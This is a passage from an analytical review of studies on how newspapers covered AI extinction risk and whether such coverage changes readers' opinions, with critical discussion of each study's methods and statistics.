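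Horváthová describes her politics as left-wing and says she began the project because she had noticed the press's focus on distant apocalypses. Some of her background facts need checking. For example, she names Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, but he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Her search ended on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so the thesis can't show how coverage developed over the summer. Ryazanov and colleagues and Sanguinetti and Palomo stopped collecting data a day later.

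### An index of anxiety in headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo, of the University of Málaga, wanted to measure "AI anxiety" in headlines rather than whether the headlines were positive or negative. By "AI anxiety" they mean the unease caused by portraying AI as a kind of alien that acts by itself and that nobody made or understands. They consider this portrayal mistaken, so a high score is meant as a criticism. Someone who thinks AI might escape human control would call some of the same headlines accurate.

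The researchers took headlines from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries: Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Mostly using software, they checked each of the 1,682 headlines for features they associated with anxiety, based on their reading of earlier research. These included whether AI was performing the action, whether its verb was one normally used for people, and whether the headline referred to the future, contained a question or addressed the reader with a pronoun. They counted naming a specific person or place as a sign of less anxiety.

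OpenAI's GPT-4o checked whether each headline presented AI as able to dehumanize people, escape human control, make humans obsolete, or help someone discriminate, kill, spread disinformation or steal. Any one of these was enough, so a headline about scams could get the same label as one about extinction.

Sanguinetti and Palomo kept nine features and combined them by principal component analysis, which replaces many measurements with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. If $z_{ij}$ is how far headline $i$ is above or below average on feature $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of that feature in sum $k$, the headline's score is

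$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_{jk}\,z_{ij}$$

They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 10. The nine features are not especially consistent with one another. Their reliability, measured by McDonald's omega, was 0.587, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

After ChatGPT's release the average score rose by 10.59%. It fell by 6.82% in the national newspapers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. The last figure looks dramatic, but it depends heavily on where the regional newspapers started. The growth rates for the two groups imply about 171 national and 102 regional headlines before the release, and 927 and 482 after it. Suppose that the scores are averages over headlines, and let $a$ and $b$ be the national and regional averages before the release. For the three percentages to be consistent,

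$$\frac{927 \times 0.932\,a + 482 \times 1.614\,b}{1409} = 1.106 \times \frac{171\,a + 102\,b}{273}$$

which gives $b \approx 0.57a$. The regional average therefore started at a little over half the national one. Afterwards it was $1.614 \times 0.57a \approx 0.93a$, almost exactly the same as the national average. So the regional press caught up with the national press over the period as a whole, although its monthly figures were higher from February.

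Much of the catching up may also have come from a change in which newspapers were writing about AI. Before the release, 79 of the roughly 102 regional headlines came from one Spanish newspaper, La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten. Afterwards its share was about a third. The regional average would have risen even if every newspaper had gone on writing exactly as before. Consistent with this, the group's 61% is larger than the rise at any of the four regional newspapers in the table below. (The fifth, Ouest France, published very few headlines about AI.)

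| Newspaper | Type | AI headlines multiplied by | Change in anxiety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung | National | 2.3 | −20% |
| The Guardian | National | 4.9 | −6% |
| La Voz de Galicia | Regional | 2.0 | +59% |
| San Francisco Chronicle | Regional | 10.7 | +50% |
| Manchester Evening News | Regional | 27 | +16% |
| Münchner Merkur | Regional | 37.6 | +19% |

Sanguinetti and Palomo argue that newsrooms that rushed into the subject had less expertise and produced more anxious headlines, with La Voz de Galicia as an exception. The evidence for this is thin, because among the other four regional newspapers, anxiety scores rose least at the two whose coverage grew most. The percentages for individual newspapers are also shaky, since those four had only about two dozen headlines between them before the release. Percentages suit this scale poorly because its zero is arbitrary.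 Adding two points to every headline's score would shrink every percentage change without altering the gaps between newspapers.

The index is a poor measure of how often newspapers wrote about extinction. It began to fall in both groups in March, the month of the pause letter. In the national newspapers, the features that became more common were mostly typical of clickbait, such as pronouns and simple wording. The study's peer reviewers asked why headlines alone were enough and how much people had checked the automated coding. Sanguinetti and Palomo replied that earlier studies had used headlines, and that they had coded by hand the headlines on which their software tools disagreed. This check would have missed headlines that the tools coded wrongly in the same way.

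### Did the press amplify a small network?

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the press passed on the fears of a small group without explaining who they were. Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who wrote *The Techlash*, a book on coverage of the big technology companies, and the article draws on another book she was preparing. By her account, two overlapping movements drove the coverage. Effective altruism encourages people to find ways to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationality movement grew up around the online forum LessWrong and writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone.

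Weiss-Blatt says that three rich donors paid for hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI, and that reporters rarely mentioned these donors. The three are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, had received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to report who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work, but says they needn't denounce the warning.

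Her explanation for the amount of coverage is that frightening stories attract readers. A Guardian article on worst-case scenarios had a headline quoting Yudkowsky on everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. Its writer said it had five times as many readers as its best-case counterpart. The investor Ian Hogarth said his essay on "God-like AI" was the most read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. Both writers were describing their own work, and neither gave their readers' ages, but their remarks help explain why an editor would commission another such article.

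Counts of headlines give less support to her description of a press flooded with doom. She cites an analysis of UK headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Horváthová reports from the same analysis that 37% were about impending danger, the most common theme. Yet Sanguinetti and Palomo found more positive than negative headlines both before and after ChatGPT, although the negative share had grown. Sanguinetti's (2025) review of research on the subject also found mostly positive coverage. The difference may be partly that British headlines were gloomier. It may also come from the methods, since software that scores emotion will count a headline about a danger as positive if it is worded cheerfully.

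Marche and others make a nearly opposite charge, that AI companies talk up the danger because it makes their products seem powerful. Horváthová adds that executives who call for regulation may end up helping to write it. Both charges concern undisclosed interests, but they are in tension. Weiss-Blatt's activists want to stop or slow the companies, so the companies would have good reason to fear their success. A journalist would ask about donors if she accepted Weiss-Blatt's charge, or about share prices and lobbying if she accepted Marche's.

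One reply to Weiss-Blatt is that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, both signed warnings, and their reputations did not depend on effective altruism. When hundreds of executives and academics sign a statement that their own technology could cause human extinction, it is news whether or not they are right, and a reporter who attributes the claim to them isn't endorsing it. Newspapers also published dissent. The Guardian ran both the article quoting Yudkowsky and Marche's attack on such fears. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester summary of research on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, describes the coverage as more nuanced and critical than people had assumed.

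This reply is a good answer to the charge of invention but a weaker one to the charge of missing context. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute wrote the two texts and gathered the signatures. Readers could reasonably want to know who had founded and funded them, as they would if a patients' group organized a statement on drug prices. The five articles that Horváthová read closely mentioned people and institutions she links to effective altruism, but none named the movement. Some of her links are doubtful, especially her description of Altman as a prominent member. Attribution is also a better defense of the Independent's report than of the cover line "The End of Humanity", which was the editors' own phrase.

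A signatory's eminence doesn't establish that the danger is real, either. Bareis, of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and two Karlsruhe colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Their review leaves out most blogs, books and commentaries, where they say much of the debate takes place, so it can't settle how strong Hinton's or Bengio's best arguments are. It does suggest that a reporter in 2023 who wanted to look beyond the names on the list would have struggled to find settled science on either side.

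## Experiments to 2026: Does reading about AI risk change opinions?

The number of extinction stories that newspapers printed in 2023 doesn't show how they affected readers. If people who read such stories are more worried than other people, the stories may have worried them, or they may have sought out the stories because they were already worried. Comparing polls from before and after a burst of coverage has a similar weakness, because other events may also have changed people's opinions. In 2023, for instance, many people also tried ChatGPT.

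An experiment avoids the problem by randomly giving one article to half of a large group and a different article to the other half. The halves should be alike on average in every other way, so a difference in their answers afterwards comes from the articles or from luck. Such experiments on AI are fairly rare. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% were surveys, and only 12.4%, about 31 studies, were survey experiments. The review also found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, although many warnings of extinction are about AI at least that capable.

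### Two frames, tested before ChatGPT

The earliest experiment comes from a University of Delaware master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*. Obozintsev (2018) gave 176 students, almost all aged 18 to 23, one of four versions of a New York Times article about software that recognizes emotions. One version used a "social progress" frame, with passages on how the software could improve medical treatment. Another used a "Pandora's box" frame, which presents a technology as a source of dangers that people may be unable to contain. The third had both sets of passages and the fourth had neither. The students then rated how hopeful, enthusiastic, worried and afraid they felt, and answered questions about AI, including how worried they were that it could threaten the existence of the human race.

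Obozintsev analysed the answers by two-way ANOVA (analysis of variance), which treats the two frames as two switches. Let $S$ be $+1$ if the article contained the progress passages and $-1$ if it didn't, and let $P$ be the same for the Pandora's box passages. A student's answer is then

$$y = \mu + \alpha S + \beta P + \gamma SP + \text{error}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the effects of each frame alone and $\gamma$, the interaction, is the extra effect of how they are combined. For each of the three, ANOVA gives a ratio $F$ of the variation the frame explains to the variation among students who read the same text. If a frame has no effect, $F$ will usually be near 1.

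Neither frame had a significant effect on its own on any answer, including the one about the human race. The only significant result was an interaction for hope and enthusiasm ($F = 5.12$, $p = 0.03$), which were highest among students who read both sets of passages. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because she ran about three dozen tests, enough for one or two to come out significant even if the passages had no effect.

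The thesis is weak evidence that frightening news has no effect. The Pandora's box passages described insurers raising fees for depressed customers and employers spotting bored staff, and did not suggest that AI might escape human control. Obozintsev also did not check whether the students read the article. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, she had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for one article, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

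Most of the students mentioned a threat to humanity when Obozintsev asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, whichever version they had read. One answered "Robot apocalypse" and another "Skynet / The Terminator movies". Obozintsev suspects the association is too strong for a single article to add much to it. A text can weaken it, though. When FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several definitions of AI, 21% of participants said their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious.

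Obozintsev's supervisor, Paul Brewer, and three other researchers then tested the same two frames on a national sample. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021), they surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020. All participants read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the progress frame). A second group read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the Pandora's box frame). A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the scores on the ban question and averaged the three answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

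Average support was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.55 after both sentences, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. Only the difference between the progress and Pandora's box sentences was statistically significant, and it was small, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.17. Support was 0.09 points lower among people who read only that AI could end humanity than among those who read neither sentence, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

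Participants also saw either no pictures or one of three pairs: the Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking household robots, or two film villains (Skynet with a Terminator, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films). The pictures alone made no clear difference, but they did when combined with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the progress sentence appeared with the Echo and Siri pictures, and lowest, at 2.22, when the warning appeared with the villains.

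That gap of about half a point is probably an overestimate, since it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.3. But the highest and lowest groups were the ones whose picture matched the text, which would rarely happen by chance. An editor who illustrates a warning with a Terminator may be adding to the warning's effect on support for AI. Bingaman and colleagues didn't ask whether people expected extinction.

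### Real articles and videos about extinction

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports an experiment from December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Georgiadis worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such risks. She recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that finds volunteers for surveys, and showed each group of 50 one real warning of extinction, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking or a Vox article. Before and after seeing it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

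In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven newer items. A TIME essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down advanced AI development raised the average estimate by 11 points. CNN and CNBC interviews about pausing AI raised it by about 9, and a Fox News article and a second TIME essay by about 4. Participants' concern, which they rated from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

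These experiments had no control group. Everyone saw a warning and answered the same question shortly before and after it. Some people may have raised their estimate because they could tell what the researchers hoped for, or because answering the first question had made them think. A group that watched an unrelated video would have shown how much of the rise came from the procedure alone.

The Observatory's other main measure is biased toward finding an effect. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction, before and after seeing an item, and the item counted as effective for anyone who added AI to the list or moved it up. On average, 40% did so in the first study. But the researchers grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who didn't change its position. If participants had changed their lists at random, some would have moved AI up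 and the item would have appeared to work.

The lists that people made before seeing anything don't have this problem. The share of participants who listed AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%. The two rounds had different volunteers, so the rise could partly be due to who signed up, although one would expect a rise after four months of heavy ChatGPT coverage.

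### The distraction claim

By mid-2023 some critics worried that warnings of extinction were drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about people and fake pornography. In June, Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and cites a Washington Post article from the following week that called the risk of extinction "purely hypothetical". Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* called stories about superintelligence important but a possible distraction. An article in The Wire argued that AI companies have a motive to warn about a hypothetical threat, because doing so costs them much less than dealing with the harm they are doing now.

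Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether readers' concern shifts in this way. They ran three experiments on Prolific in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Nobody took part in more than one study, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results.

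The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a catastrophic danger, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

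Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on capability (how likely they thought AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). If the distraction claim is true of readers, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower than people who have read nothing.

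The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, they also report P values adjusted upward. A P value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
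| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
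| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. The average rating rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, as it would if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. Concern about immediate risks mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Participants, even those who had just read about extinction, still rated immediate risks well above existential ones, both in likelihood and in AI's capability to cause them. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this as support for its view that one worry about AI usually adds to another.

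The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. After reading about extinction, people thought that harms such as bias would matter less if they happened, perhaps because almost anything looks minor by comparison. The adjusted P value is just above 0.05 and the fall didn't recur in Study 3, but it is still hard to dismiss. The change in Study 3 was 0.11 with a P value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a true change probably between −0.2 and +0.4. The Study 2 result is well outside that range, and chance doesn't easily explain the gap. Study 2 differed from Study 3 in that half of its participants were British and each rated one statement about immediate risks rather than all of them. Either difference could matter, but Hoes and Gilardi don't establish whether it did.

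Supporters of the distraction claim can also say that the experiments tested only part of it. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. If ministers spent 2023 preparing for a summit on catastrophic risks, they may have neglected a law on biased hiring software even though voters' concern about bias never fell. A survey experiment can't detect this, which would take a study of how legislators, funders and editors spent their time and money. The experiments also don't show why executives warn about extinction, which is the point of the argument in The Wire.

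The study's timing is also a problem, because the control group read no headlines during the study but had lived through the coverage of 2023. If that coverage had already drawn attention away from present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and five more headlines would have made little difference. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

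The results count against the simplest version of the claim, that readers who learn to fear extinction stop caring about bias. Supporting the version about institutions would require evidence on institutions themselves.

### Which warnings people find compelling

Some people who want the public to take AI risk seriously complain that talk of extinction doesn't get anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about their own death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling,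 forces people to choose, whereas a rating scale would let them approve of every message.

Messages about jobs did best, messages about children came second, and messages about existential risk came last. The paper's summary calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. These young adults seem a little more receptive to it than older adults, though a national sample of this size would include only about 120 of them, too few to make the exact rank reliable.

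This test measured which messages people preferred, so a message's rank among the 18 doesn't show whether it changes opinions. Even a message that comes last may shift beliefs, as extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's study. The two results are compatible if reading about extinction makes people think it more likely without making them want to do anything about it. Opinion researchers would describe this as a change in belief without a change in the issue's salience.

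### A book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' answers to an anonymous survey taken before and after the event.

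The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Attendees chose from seven probability ranges. About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across the two surveys. The median answer among those 89 moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints of these ranges and report a rise from 50% to 70%.

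The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people answered in ranges and the median can only stay put or jump a whole range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who said they had known little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimate.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
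|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is plausible, since an argument is more likely to move someone who hasn't heard it before. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might decide in hindsight that they had known very little, which would put the most impressed people in the "a little" row.

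The audience chose to attend, which people who find the idea absurd rarely do, and was already far more worried than most people. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question, although theirs didn't assume that companies would be unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The same talk might not change a random 22-year-old's opinion, or might change it much more.

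The study also lacked a control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. This is good evidence that the answers rose, but it doesn't show why. The cause could have been the arguments, an hour among worried people, or a wish to be polite to the speaker. People who answered only one survey could also have skewed the result, for example if unconvinced people left before the second. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. A better design would have randomly picked half the audience to answer the question only on arrival and the other half only at the end. The first half's answers would then have shown what the second half would have said without the talk.

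### Effects by age, and how long they last

None of these studies reports separately how much a text changed the opinions of younger and older people. Obozintsev's participants were nearly all young, so she had no older comparison group. Georgiadis set out to study the influence of age, but her published summary gives differences only by gender and education. Hoes and Gilardi give no breakdown by age in their article. Only four of the 89 participants at Harvard were undergraduates. Trippenbach and colleagues give results by age only for which messages people preferred.

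Hoes and Gilardi's data are public, but even their largest study is probably too small to show whether the effect differed by age. If a fifth of the participants were under 30, the margin of error on the difference between the effect on them and the effect on everyone else would be about 2.5 times the margin on the overall effect. On the ten-point capability scale, where the extinction headlines raised ratings by 0.31, the two effects would have to differ by about 0.7 points to be distinguishable from chance. So nobody knows whether the coverage of 2023 affected 20-year-olds more than 60-year-olds.

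The studies also don't establish how long the effects lasted. Every team measured opinions in the same session as the text or the talk, and none reports following up with its participants later. The measured effects could overstate the lasting ones, since people forget. They could also understate the effects in real life, where someone may see dozens of warnings over several years instead of five headlines in one sitting. Georgiadis points to earlier research in which about half of such effects tended to persist. If that held for her participants, the average rise of 6.8 points in their estimates of extinction risk would have shrunk to about 3.4.

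## 2024 to 2026: What newspapers report about AI risk now

The people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read five items about AI catastrophe in one sitting. Someone following the news would take much longer to see that many. In counts published since 2025, only a few percent of articles about AI mention human extinction, far fewer than mention economic harm, deception or invasions of privacy. Most of these counts stop in 2024, and two cover the period just before ChatGPT. A commercial firm's count runs to June 2026.

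### How often articles mention extinction

The largest of these counts comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, to find English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept those from 277 national news outlets whose politics the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, which left 163,314 links. Paywalls and dead pages blocked most of the downloads, so they analysed 42,853 articles from 27 countries. The coding had four steps:

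1. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the 32,439 articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, good or bad.
2. It then summarized each harm that those articles reported, which gave 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles.
3. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They started from a list of risks drawn from government and company policies. The list had no entry for existential risk, so they added one, along with 15 other new categories.
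4. GPT-4o sorted the remaining summaries into the same categories.

The existential category covers the end of the human race, loss of control over AI that results in war, and AI that acts against human interests. This is close to what AI researchers mean by an existential threat, although a war could fall far short of killing everyone. The table gives the share of articles that reported each kind of harm, and the last column gives the figures as shares of all the articles analysed. An article can count in several rows.

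| Risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm | Share of all 42,853 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation, unstable markets | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, hate speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
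| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, mining | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Economic harms, which are part of the societal category, appeared in 25.3% of the articles that reported a harm, three and a half times the share for existential risk.

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories. The researchers started with twelve but dropped six because GPT-4o missed too many of the cases that people had marked. In the six they kept, GPT-4o found at least 70% of those cases, but in some categories more than a third of its labels differed from the human ones. These errors could make the measured share of existential-risk articles too high or too low. If GPT-4o missed 30% of these articles and wrongly included none, the true share would still be only about 10% (7.2% ÷ 0.7).

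The researchers also counted articles that mentioned extinction in only one sentence, so the share of articles mainly about extinction must be smaller. If the articles they couldn't download were similar to the rest, the 277 outlets published about 4,500 articles over 34 months that mentioned existential risk, or about 16 each. On average, someone who read everything in one outlet would have seen such an article about every two months.

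Freethink described a press "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in the months after ChatGPT's release, while the 7.2% is an average over nearly three years. The different periods may explain why the two seem to conflict. The share was probably higher around May 2023, when the biggest warnings came out.

Counting articles also gives a cover story the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page. Frightening articles can draw more readers, as the Guardian's worst-case article did in 2023. But even if every article that mentioned extinction had drawn five times the usual audience, they would have made up only about an eighth of all reading about AI. So extinction was not the main topic of the coverage, but a few very prominent stories could easily have made it seem that way.

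The 2.8% is also well above the 0.4% that CSET researchers found for their "Killer Robots" frame between 2012 and 2020. Leaving press releases out of their database would raise their figure only to about 0.7%. The rest of the gap probably includes some real growth, but the size of that growth is unclear because GPT-4o would also catch warnings that their phrase list missed.

### Left, right and six countries

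The same researchers used the same database and period for a closer comparison, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The two samples almost certainly overlap, so the studies aren't independent evidence. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of earlier lists of AI risks. It matched the human coders much better than before, with an F1 score of 0.90 compared with 0.60. (F1 combines how many cases the software finds with how many of its labels are right, and 1 is perfect.)

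South African outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harms most often, in 44.6% of their articles, and Israeli outlets least often, in 25.1%. Australian and British outlets put more stress on deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, at about 38% each. US outlets had the lowest share for misuse, 31.1%. The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the study doesn't establish what caused them.

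The researchers also compared US outlets by political leaning. They had about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets and about 970 from left-leaning ones, so differences of less than five or six points between the two groups could be due to chance.

| Harm reported | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
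| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often meant opposite things by the same category of risk. In the discrimination category, right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets reported the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition program flagged her as a carjacking suspect. Under misuse, right-leaning outlets worried that the government would make AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

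This study has no separate category for extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". In that category, left-leaning outlets wrote about how easily people can get around ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI powerful enough to destroy humankind or escape control. The category made up 20% of the American articles, but that figure gives little indication of how often either concern appeared because it combines complaints that AI works badly with fears that it will become too powerful.

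The 27-country study does separate them, and it also found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often. They did so in 9.1% of their articles that reported a harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. The share was much higher for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, at 23.1%, but that could represent as few as three articles out of 13.

### Is American coverage unusually gloomy?

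American coverage of AI is more negative than coverage in several other places, but American coverage of other subjects is more negative too. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini write the moral of each article with two or three keywords. Keywords such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were more typical of North American articles, and "progress" and "cooperation" were less typical.

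They also collected 4,000 articles that weren't about AI, 1,000 from each region. The software rated about 33% of the North American articles on AI as negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. It rated about 41% of the articles on other subjects as negative in North America and 15–25% elsewhere. By this measure, North American coverage of AI was less negative than the region's other news.

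The comparison articles may not resemble news in general, though. They came from those that a search for "AI" returned but a filter rejected, including pieces that mentioned AI in passing and false matches such as "Air India".

Piper and Pearman also found that morals urging caution were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles on AI than in those from elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when they adjusted for whether an article was negative, and they conclude that most of it reflects a general habit of negative reporting. That adjustment probably removes too much, because a reporter may write a negative article out of worry about AI. The comparison with articles on other subjects doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence for their conclusion.

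If bad news is the norm on every subject, a gloomy article about AI may not stand out to young Americans as a special warning. This is only a guess, because Piper and Pearman did not study readers.

### Who gets to speak

The tone of an article depends heavily on whom the journalist quotes. In *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The study appeared in January 2026, but the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

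Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted no such people. University researchers who were building a system tended to be as positive about it as company staff were. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which mainly stressed drawbacks.

Overall, 46% of the articles leaned toward benefits and 37% toward costs. Vicsek and colleagues still describe the tone as cautious, because few articles made grand promises and many dwelt on what AI couldn't yet do. Technical shortcomings were the most common complaint, in 53% of the articles. About 90% focused on the present. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and only five mentioned massive job losses. Allaham and colleagues later found harms to the economy in about a tenth of all their articles. Those harms include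 more than lost jobs, but the contrast suggests that worry about work became much more common in the news after 2022.

In June 2022 the Washington Post ran two opinion pieces, two days apart, on the idea that a Google AI might be alive. One treated the AI itself as the possible danger. It asked what would follow if the AI was alive, and raised the possibility that humans had made something they could not govern. The other focused on the company selling the AI. It was by Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired after a dispute over the ethics of its AI. They wrote that they had warned Google that people might believe its AI was alive, and urged journalists to hold companies to account instead of being dazzled by their systems.

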